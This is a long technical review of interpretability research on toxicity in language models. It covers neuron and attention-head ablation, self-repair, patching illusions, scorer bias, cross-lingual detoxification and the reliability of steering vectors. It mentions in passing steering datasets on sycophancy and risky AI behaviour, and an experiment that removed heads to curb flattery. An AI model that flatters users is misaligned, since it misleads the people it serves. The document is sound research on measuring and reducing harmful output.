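In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. The distinction matters for toxicity because a gated neuron can promote insults with one sign and suppress them with the other. Cammarata says the figure is rough and depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

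Anthropic published similar results in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Yet making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of them related to that fact. The fact was spread across many neurons even though each one could be interpreted, and the same could easily be true of toxicity. One neuron might promote a particular slur, another general contempt and another sexual insults, and there might be thousands more like them.

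In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. These detection and steering results don't show whether a few components cause most of a model's toxicity.

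In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its feed-forward blocks, called experts, for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these experts raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. This suggests that weak activations matter little, which seems at first to conflict with DPO working through tiny changes to half of all neurons.

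There are at least two ways to reconcile these findings. First, the strongest neurons differ from token to token, so a model can rely on a few at each step and still use many over a whole text. Second, few tokens in ordinary text are toxic, so toxicity can change a lot while loss on ordinary text barely changes. Repeating Yang and colleagues' patching with only the strongest activations at each token would test whether the weaker ones matter for toxicity.

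*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% extra loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A fixed list of a few hundred neurons would therefore probably cover less of what a larger model does.

Even if thousands of neurons write the toxicity, a few attention heads could still cause it from upstream. When a head adds a vector $o$ to the residual stream, it changes the gate input of each neuron that reads the stream next by $k_i \cdot o$ (ignoring normalisation), so one head could switch on many neurons at once. Patching feed-forward neurons reproduced most or all of DPO's effect without changing the heads' weights. Removing toxicity therefore doesn't require retraining the heads, but they may still help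 produce it. To find out whether they do, researchers have to intervene on the heads themselves.

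## Why switching off a head can mislead

Ablating one head at a time can miss the heads that cause toxic output. Suppose that a model writes an insult whenever the total along a toxic direction exceeds 1, and that only heads A and B add to this total, 1.5 each. Removing either head leaves 1.5, so the model still writes the insult. Removing both leaves 0, and the insult disappears. The same two heads give a different result if the threshold is 2:

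| Heads still working | Total | Insult if the threshold is 1 | Insult if the threshold is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Only A | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| Only B | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| Neither | 0 | No | No |

A set of heads is necessary for toxic output if removing the set ends that output. It is sufficient if the output still appears when every other candidate head is switched off. Suppose there are two candidate heads. If toxic output needs only one of them working, each head is sufficient but not necessary, so the two are redundant. If it needs both, each head is necessary but not sufficient. In either case, the pair together is both necessary and sufficient.

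Activation patching can test both properties. Copying a head's output from a harmless run into a toxic one (noising) tests whether the head is necessary, and copying it from a toxic run into a harmless one (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that noising finds every component of a serial circuit, where each step is needed, but only the output component of a parallel one. Denoising does the reverse. A researcher who uses only one of the two tests can therefore miss most of a circuit.

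*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealised model, in which patching any one of several redundant components changes the decision but ablating any one of them does not. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found that the effects of patching and ablation differed by between 0.22 and 0.85 on five circuits in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the usual scale for patching, 1 means the patch fully restores the original behaviour.

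Testing sets of heads instead of single heads would solve the problem, but there are too many sets to test. LLaMA-3-8B has 523,776 pairs of heads. Researchers therefore usually test heads one at a time, rank them, and ablate the top-ranked ones. With a threshold of 1, this ranking would put A and B at the bottom.

Changing a single head often has too little effect. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal makes a classifier assign a model's narrative to a chosen class. In 50 of 54 cases, removing no single head was enough. Repairing the damage also usually required restoring more than one head. With the heads removed, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 test items correctly. Restoring the best single head raised this to 5.5, and restoring all of them raised it to 8.

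### Self-repair

In the example, head B behaves the same when head A is switched off. In real models, later components often change their output after an ablation in ways that tend to make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured how much later layers compensate when a whole attention layer is ablated, using 1,209 factual prompts and Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model. It compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's answer through the residual stream, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers are free to respond. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

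After the ablation, a later attention layer made up part of the loss by contributing more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally push the answer's logit down, made up the rest by pushing it down less. Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

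Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads on ordinary training text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

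Some of this repair involves no other head or neuron. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, which lowers $S$ to $S'$ and scales up everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S' = 1.02$. Switching off the head then changes the logit by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough guide.

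Another part of the compensation comes from later neurons that counteract the head while it is on. If a head adds 1 to the logit of an insult and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

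### Finding the backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a real case like the two-head example. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary", and three heads do most of the copying of the name. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight known backup heads roughly triple their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well has an effect 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

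The method ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads already removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking separated the known backup heads from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score computed only from the intact model.

The researchers also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that disturbed the model about as much as the real set did. When they removed these sets instead, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the backups were responding to the loss of particular heads. Holding normalisation fixed made the signal clearer, with an AUROC of 0.98.

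Researchers disagree about whether backups switch on after an ablation or were already working. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that backups were already working, and that ablation mostly releases their existing opposition to the main components. They had four chat models judge statements as true or false, and changed the signal of the one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict. Of 81 later components, 68 responded in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons even in the unmodified model.

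In the study, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation examined, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. One likely reason is that the study's interventions mostly reversed a signal, which needn't shorten the residual stream. The study covered a single task with a one-word answer, and reports that it is unclear how the result carries over to generated text.

Both processes may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup heads contributed more with each removal, while heads that had been suppressing the copied word gradually stopped doing so.

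The label "backup" is also disputed. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports that four of the supposed backups in GPT-2 Small have about the same effect whether or not the main heads are present. In the same circuit, the measured effect of one suppressing head went from −1.25 to +0.27 when the main heads were removed. A head's role can reverse depending on which other heads are working, so any fixed list of heads that promote toxicity may be unreliable.

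Components often oppose each other even when nothing has been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that each layer partly reverses the previous one in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers was about −0.2. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so measurements of compensation in GPT-2 may be a poor guide to newer models.

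Some circuits have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that four models use to represent whether something is alive, searched again with the same method, and found no compact replacement, though this doesn't rule out a more distributed one. Training can also affect self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-2 on the name task increased self-repair for the head it examined.

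None of these experiments measured toxic output. Self-repair could help explain why most of LLaMA-3-8B's toxicity survived the removal of 36 heads in *CausalDetox*, and why removing 15 heads had so little effect in the 70B model. That explanation would not support the localisation claim, though. If other components can produce the toxicity once the chosen heads are gone, those heads are not necessary for it, and the set of components that matter is larger.

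### Heads with several jobs

A head may also be the wrong unit to switch off. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer of GPT-2 Small, using the outputs of all its heads together. Each feature is therefore a long vector with one segment $d_{i,k}$ per head, and the share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

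$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

One researcher inspected the ten features with the largest shares for each of the model's 144 heads and judged whether those features were related.

| Top ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.5% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| Several unrelated groups | 118 | 81.9% |

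The paper's estimate that at least 90% of heads have several unrelated roles counts every head outside the first row as multi-purpose. If we treat the second row as single-purpose too, the figure is about 85%. Both figures depend on one person's judgement of what counts as related. The annotator labelled one head multi-purpose because it tracked several unrelated topics, but Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that it could also be called a general "context" head.

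They confirmed one case without the autoencoder. Head 2 in layer 10 copies digits from earlier in the text and helps complete web addresses. Ablating it reduced performance on each task more than ablating any other head in that layer.

A function can also be spread over several heads. In a small two-layer model, three heads each accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a feature that was active in questions beginning with "Which". Another feature, which predicts "board" when an earlier phrase repeats, came almost entirely from one head (94%). The survey of all 144 heads would tend to miss shared functions, because it was designed to look at features that depend mostly on one head.

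Removing a "toxic" head probably also removes other abilities. If several heads contribute to an insult, switching them off one at a time may not make any of them stand out. Ablating a toxic feature across a whole attention layer would avoid both problems, but it would not show which heads were involved.

### What to put in the head's place

Besides zero and mean ablation, researchers use resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on another text. The three methods can give very different results.

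Ahmad and colleagues put all three on one scale. Suppose a head writes 3 along a toxic direction on a toxic sentence and 1 on its neutral rewrite. The midpoint is 2, and each sentence lies 1 away from it. If the toxic sentence counts as $+1$ and the neutral one as $-1$, a replacement value $v$ has the dose $\lambda = v - 2$.

| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Average over equal numbers of toxic and neutral sentences | 2 | 0 |
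| Average over mostly harmless text | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| Output on the neutral rewrite | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |
| Original output with its sign flipped | −3 | −5 |

In this example, zero ablation pushes the head further from the toxic sentence than the neutral rewrite does, so it does more than remove the toxic signal. Flipping the sign, as Basile and colleagues did in Mistral-7B, pushes it much further still. Ahmad and colleagues found that later components responded roughly in proportion to the dose only between $-1$ and $1$. Outside that range, the intervention creates activations that the model may never produce by itself. The dose also varies between prompts because the gap between toxic and neutral outputs varies.

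Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation disturbs normalisation more than mean ablation or resampling does. They measured the normalisation ratio $S/S'$ for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where that head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on every token with zero ablation, on 98.75% with mean ablation and on 90.66% with resampling. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head itself had been raising that logit. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding normalisation fixed.

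Resampling keeps the head's output realistic, but single draws are noisy, and McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts. When studying toxicity, the source text also matters. An output from another abusive sentence may leave the toxic signal in place, while one from an unrelated recipe removes the topic along with the insult. A neutral rewrite of the same sentence is the best source because it removes the insult but keeps the topic.

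### Patching a dormant pathway

Researchers sometimes patch one direction within a component instead of its whole output. If the direction is a unit vector $u$, patching from run A into run B gives

$$x_B' = x_B + (u \cdot x_A - u \cdot x_B)\,u$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can change the output even when the model doesn't use the component for the task. For example, a component might have two coordinates. The first is 2 on toxic prompts and 0 on harmless ones, but no later component uses it. The second would trigger an insult at a value of 1, but it is 0 on both kinds of prompt. The activations are therefore $(2, 0)$ on toxic prompts and $(0, 0)$ on harmless ones.

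Patching the whole activation from the toxic run into the harmless one gives $(2, 0)$, which triggers nothing. Patching only along $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(1, 1)$, and the model writes an insult. This makes $u$ look as if it carries toxicity, but the prompts differ only in the first coordinate, and the insult comes from the second, a dormant pathway that the patch activates.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small that contributes almost nothing to the name task. They consider feed-forward layers especially vulnerable because these layers usually have several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so many activation patterns cancel out before they reach it. The same effect may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the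 residual stream that passed their further tests, so patching a subspace isn't always misleading.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition can count even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

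The difficulty arises partly because the same model can be described in two ways. In the example, the second coordinate is half the difference between $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, so we could say that the component contains two active toxicity signals that happen to cancel. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many layers contain pairs that cancel exactly. The later evidence that partial opposition is widespread makes cancellation less strange, but it doesn't show that exact cancellation is common. Under either description, patching the whole component has no effect, so comparing the two patches is a useful check.

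### Copying 17 heads between models

An exploratory experiment from August 2026 shows how much the conclusion can depend on the direction of the test and the measure. A researcher took a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, searched 784 heads and 224 slices of feed-forward layers for units that would repair it, and selected 17 heads in layers 12 to 19. For each question, the researcher also ran the original model and copied these heads' outputs from it into the fine-tuned one. A language model then rated the answers to 36 new questions without being told which method had produced them.

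| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Copying the heads repaired the model almost completely. A similar search on Llama-3.1-8B raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model. But the heads may only have passed on a problem that began elsewhere. The researcher describes the fine-tuning as a change to feed-forward layers, and the units it changed most were not the ones that altered the model's behaviour.

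Adding the direction that separates the two models to the original Qwen model largely failed to make its answers unsafe. Two of 15 answers became unsafe, against one with a random direction of the same size. Safe answers fell from 14 to 9, and to 12 with the random direction. By contrast, adding GPT-4o's toxic persona feature made answers unsafe, and subtracting it made them safer. The researcher did not copy the 17 heads from the bad model into the good one, so the experiment does not show whether those heads are sufficient to produce bad advice.

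The same intervention looked very different when measured by logits. On multiple-choice questions, the original model preferred safe answers by 25.1 logits. Adding the direction reduced this preference to −0.2, while adding the random direction reduced it only to 19.9. From the logits alone, the researcher would have reported a clear success, but a model's preference between two fixed answers is evidently a poor guide to the text it writes.

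These results come from one random seed and small samples, and they concern bad medical advice rather than toxicity. The copied heads also shifted an unrelated science score by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for random units, so part of the repair may be less specific than it looks.

### Controls for a claim about toxic heads

A convincing claim that a few heads cause a model's toxic output would need these controls:

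1. Choose the heads on one set of prompts and test them on others, including prompts and scorers that can reveal toxicity without swear words.
2. Compare them with many random sets of the same size from the same layers. Some of these sets should also damage the model's predictions about as much as the chosen heads do.
3. Compare them with feed-forward neurons, since a result for heads alone can't show that heads are the main source.
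4. Test both directions. Removing the heads' toxic signal should end most of the toxic output, and copying their outputs from toxic runs into matched harmless runs should produce it.
5. Search again for backups after removing the heads, then remove those too. Holding later components at their original activations shows how much they had compensated.
6. Use at least two kinds of replacement, such as the mean and the output on a neutral rewrite, and repeat the test with normalisation held fixed.
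7. If the intervention patches only one direction within a head, patch the head's whole output as well.
8. Judge full continuations over several random seeds, with some ratings by people who don't know which method produced the text.
9. Measure fluency, general ability and other traits. In the August experiment, three heads in the first layer passed a science test when the researcher removed them to reduce flattery, but removing them cut a separate measure of agreeableness from 99% to between 51% and 82%.

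## How context changes the representation of toxicity

A toxicity direction computed from one set of texts may fail on another for two reasons. The label may depend on context, as when friends insult each other as a joke. Or the model may encode toxicity differently even though the label stays the same, for instance because the abuse is in Hindi or comes late in a long conversation. Better labels would help only with the first problem.

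### Labels that depend on context

The sentence "He called me an idiot, but he was just joking" contains an insult, but the writer is only reporting it. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses it as an example where a vector for the word alone would be misleading. Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025), in *HatePrototypes*, cite earlier tests in which hate speech classifiers also kept making errors on negation, euphemisms and counter-speech, which argues against hate and often quotes it.

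Reclaimed slurs are harder still, because a member of the group may use the same word affectionately that an outsider uses as abuse. If a dataset contains only the comment, and nothing about its author or audience, neither an annotator nor a probe can tell the two uses apart. Dialect causes a related problem when annotators mistake its ordinary words for rudeness, because a probe trained on their labels will partly detect the dialect.

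Annotators also disagree when they have the same information, as they did on more than half of the tweets in the Implicit Hate corpus. Suppose that 60% of people would call a certain comment toxic. The majority of three random annotators calls it toxic with probability

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

A different panel would label this comment non-toxic about 35% of the time, so no probe can match a new panel's labels on comments like this one more than about 65% of the time, however clearly the model represents what the comment means.

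### How a biased scorer changes the direction

A biased scorer can make a swear-word direction look like a toxicity direction. Take 1,000 texts, and suppose that "toxic" ought to mean hostile:

| | Hostile | Not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 150 | 150 |
| No swearing | 150 | 550 |

Suppose swearing adds a vector $s$ to the activation and hostility adds a vector $h$. With correct labels, the difference of means is $h + 0.29s$, because half of the hostile texts contain swearing, compared with 21% of the others. But if a scorer labels a text toxic whenever it contains a swear word, the difference of means is $s + 0.29h$, which is mostly the swearing vector.

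A probe that detects only swearing then matches the scorer's labels on all 1,000 texts. It classifies hostility correctly in 700 of them, which is no better than labelling every text "not hostile". If steering removes every swear word but leaves the hostility, the toxicity measured by the scorer falls from 30% to zero, although 30% of the texts are still hostile. Toxicity therefore appears perfectly readable and steerable, but neither result measures hostility.

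Real scorers have similar but less extreme biases. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that standard classifiers do worse on implicit hate than on explicit hate. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluations, reports that ToxiGen was created because existing detectors relied too much on mentions of minority groups, so they missed subtle hate and flagged harmless statements. By the same arithmetic, these detectors' labels would add the names of groups to the toxic direction.

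Checking the output with a second scorer helps only if the second scorer has different biases. In the example, human ratings of the 150 politely hostile texts and the 150 friendly ones with swearing would expose the mistake. This matters for DeStein, which selected its toxic texts by Perspective score, so any bias in Perspective would carry over into the steering vectors.

### From explicit abuse to implicit hate

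To test whether hate detection transfers between datasets, Proskurina and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, BERT and OPT-125M, on one dataset and tested them on another. HateXplain and OLID contain mostly explicit abuse, unlike the Implicit Hate corpus.

They also replaced each fine-tuned classifier with a simpler rule. They averaged the last-layer activations of 500 hateful and 500 harmless training texts from the dataset under test, scaled both averages to length 1, and assigned each new text to the closer one. If $\tilde\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu_0$ are the scaled averages, a text with activation $x$ counts as hateful when

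$$x \cdot (\tilde\mu_1 - \tilde\mu_0) > 0$$

This is a linear classifier along a difference of means. The table reports macro-F1 for OPT-125M. Macro-F1 is the average over both classes of a score that penalises missed cases and false alarms.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Original classifier | New class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate | Implicit Hate | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| HateXplain | Implicit Hate | 60.6 | 66.9 |
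| OLID | Implicit Hate | 57.7 | 61.9 |
| HateXplain | HateXplain | 78.5 | 77.9 |
| Implicit Hate | HateXplain | 58.8 | 67.0 |
| OLID | OLID | 80.5 | 81.2 |
| Implicit Hate | OLID | 46.5 | 64.6 |

On implicit hate, the classifiers trained on explicit abuse scored 15 to 18 points lower than the one trained on implicit hate. Computing a new direction from the implicit hate dataset recovered only 4 to 6 of those points. So the activations contained some information about implicit hate that the original classifiers did not use.

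Some of the gap probably comes from the labels, since OLID marks offensive language and the Implicit Hate corpus marks hate towards groups. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier studies in which differences in dataset design and annotation affected transfer more than the choice of model did. Isolating the effect of the model's encoding would require the same annotators to label explicit and implicit texts by a single rule.

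Incitement was the hardest category. Models fine-tuned on other datasets classified only 40% to 58% of these tweets correctly. Models trained on explicit abuse consistently misclassified the tweet "White Alabama is counting on you", which contains no abusive word and reads as incitement only if the reader assumes a threat.

Proskurina and colleagues also used the class averages from one dataset on another, and concluded that averages from explicit and implicit hate are interchangeable. But they had fine-tuned the model on the dataset they were testing, which weakens the evidence for a shared direction. Fine-tuning pushes the representations of hateful and harmless texts apart, so any reasonable direction may then separate them. Both models are also far smaller than the ones people steer.

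A linear probe can still detect implicit hate when it is trained on examples of it. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) trained linear probes on NV-Embed, a model that turns a text into a single vector. On ToxiGen, the probe scored within about two points of a fully fine-tuned version of the same model. Yu and colleagues found no direction on ToxiGen that worked under ablation in the chat models they studied. The two results are compatible because Yu and colleagues tested whether a direction could steer the model.

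Two datasets can also share a direction even when a probe trained on one transfers poorly to the other. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives an example from research on truth in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on one unusual kind of lying did much worse than chance on ordinary true and false statements (AUROC of about 0.28), but a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

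A probe can fail to transfer between two datasets even when a single direction separates toxic from harmless texts in both. Suppose that toxic texts differ from harmless ones by $(1, 2)$ in one dataset and by $(1, -2)$ in another. The dot product of these vectors is $1 - 4 = -3$, so a probe along the first scores harmless texts in the second dataset as more toxic than the toxic ones. But the direction $(1, 0)$ separates the two kinds of text in both datasets. A probe trained on explicit and implicit abuse together would therefore be a useful complement to the transfer tests.

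### Other languages

Some of the best evidence for a shared representation of toxicity comes from detoxification across languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, fine-tuned multilingual models with DPO on the English pairs that Lee, Bai and colleagues had made for GPT-2. They tested the models on about 1,000 toxic prompts, mostly translations, in each of 17 languages, with 25 continuations per prompt. The toxicity figures are the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, averaged over the languages.

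| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7, 23.7 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1, 21.6 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3, 19.9 |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8, 18.3 |

The reductions were smaller in the larger models, probably because the researchers trained less than 2% of those models' parameters.

To explain the transfer, they trained an English toxicity probe on mGPT and took the 100 value vectors closest to it. The probe was 94.3% accurate, almost the same as in the original GPT-2 study. But 90.4% of the Jigsaw comments used here were non-toxic, so always answering "non-toxic" would be nearly as accurate.

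Of the 100 neurons, 36 were active while mGPT continued toxic English prompts. Some of their value vectors promote related words in several languages at once, such as sexual terms in English, Spanish and Russian. The same neurons were active on toxic prompts in many of the other languages, and DPO made them less active in all 17.

Subtracting a constant from the activations of these 36 neurons lowered average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032. Li, Yong and Bach conclude that the neurons cause toxic output in all the languages, and that DPO transfers because it suppresses them. But in each layer the edit subtracts a fixed multiple of the sum of the toxic value vectors, so it is ordinary steering, like inference-time intervention. Its success in 17 languages supports the idea that the languages share a toxicity direction, but it is weak evidence that these neurons produced the toxicity. When Yang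 and colleagues patched 256 toxic neurons in other models to their levels after DPO, they reproduced at most a quarter of DPO's effect.

In mGPT, the transfer was weakest for Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which have the least training text of the 17 languages. Across languages, the reduction in toxicity correlated at 0.73 with how well the model's activations matched a sentence to its English translation. We would expect this if languages share a toxic direction to the extent that the model represents them alike, but the amount of training text could explain both the reduction and the match.

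*Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) reports that detoxification generally works across languages, but that two models trained on English examples generalised poorly to Chinese and Hindi.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) tested how well toxicity can be read from sparse autoencoder features of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B in 13 languages. The researchers scored each feature by the share of toxic texts that activate it minus the share of harmless texts that do. They kept at most ten features from a layer and called a text toxic if any of them was active. In English, this rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 on a balanced test set, where calling everything toxic would give 0.67.

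The English features also worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. Selecting features separately for each language produced lists that overlapped most in the middle layers and between European languages. Features transferred better between languages in the larger model.

None of these results shows whether the shared representation encodes toxicity or swearing. A direction that promotes the same obscenity in English, Spanish and Russian would transfer between languages as well as one that promotes hostility. Li, Yong and Bach also scored every language with Perspective and did not examine insults specific to one culture. A set of polite insults in several languages would better test whether the representation encodes toxicity.

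### Inputs that steering pushes the wrong way

Steering that works on average can have the opposite effect on individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers. The datasets cover personas, truthfulness, flattery and risky AI behaviour rather than toxic text. For each question, the researchers measured the gap between the logits of the two answers at seven steering strengths and fitted a line to the results. The line's slope is positive if steering worked as intended and negative if it had the opposite effect.

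In several datasets, almost half of the slopes were negative, which an average can easily hide. For example, if steering moves 55% of inputs by $+1$ and the other 45% by $-0.5$, the average change is $0.55 - 0.225 = 0.325$, which looks like a modest success.

Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. In some datasets the model was easier to steer towards the intended answer when that answer was labelled "A", and in others when it was labelled "B". This bias remained even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the data they used to compute the vectors. In a toxicity dataset, the length or topic of a text could have a similar effect.

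Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts mostly stayed easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. But steering vectors tended to transfer less well the more the new prompt changed the model's unsteered behaviour. This tendency was weak, but it suggests that a vector computed from ordinary text may work worst when a user asks for abuse, which is when a developer most needs it.

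The researchers also conclude that successful steering on inputs like the training data supports the linear representation hypothesis only locally, because any smooth function looks linear over a small enough region. The claim that a single toxic direction holds for the whole model requires global linearity, and testing it requires inputs that differ from the training data.

Agarwal, Navani and Barez (2025), in *Context Matters*, studied how well linear probes and steering generalise across scenarios. According to a survey by Lee and colleagues, the study covered hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, but not toxicity, in Qwen 2.5 7B and LLaMA 2 13B. Both probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model.

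Detoxification studies could check for the same problem by reporting the share of prompts for which steering makes the continuations more toxic. They would need many continuations per prompt, because a single continuation can be more toxic by chance. They should also score the generated text instead of relying on logits.

### Predicting unreliable steering

In a thesis that appeared online in February 2026, Braun looks for signs of unreliable steering in the training activations. The experiments again use Llama-2-7B-Chat and two-answer datasets, 36 in total, none of which concern toxicity. For each training example $i$, let $\delta_i$ be the activation with the desired answer minus the activation with the undesired one. The steering vector is the average of these differences.

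Steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions. Suppose that each $\delta_i$ has length 1 and that the average cosine similarity between pairs is $c$. With many examples, the average vector $\bar\delta$ satisfies

$$\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2 \approx c$$

The average cosine similarity between a single difference and the steering vector is therefore about $\sqrt{c}$. This is 0.9 when $c$ is 0.81, so a typical difference lies close to the steering vector's direction, but only 0.2 when $c$ is 0.04, in which case many differences may well have a negative similarity to it.

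Steering was also more reliable when the activations for desired and undesired answers were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but noisy examples could also lower the agreement. If toxic sentences and their rewrites also differ in topic or length, each $\delta_i$ includes those differences, which lower $c$ even if toxicity itself is perfectly linear.

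The thesis also compares seven ways of writing the training prompts. For the same behaviour, these produced vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a related workshop paper, reports that all seven worked on average, but their effects varied greatly between inputs and were often the opposite of what was intended. So a vector that steers a behaviour isn't necessarily the model's only direction for it.

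Checking both signs for toxicity takes little compute because it requires no generated text. A useful first step would be to compare $c$ for ParaDetox, where many rewrites only remove a swear word, with $c$ for pairs of implicitly hateful and harmless sentences. If the second value is much lower, a single vector will probably be less reliable for implicit hate.

### Directions that flip during a conversation

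A direction can also change while a model is in use. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. They trained linear probes on its activations for correct and incorrect answers to yes/no questions, asked without any earlier conversation. They then asked other questions after several turns of conversation and calculated a margin:

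$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

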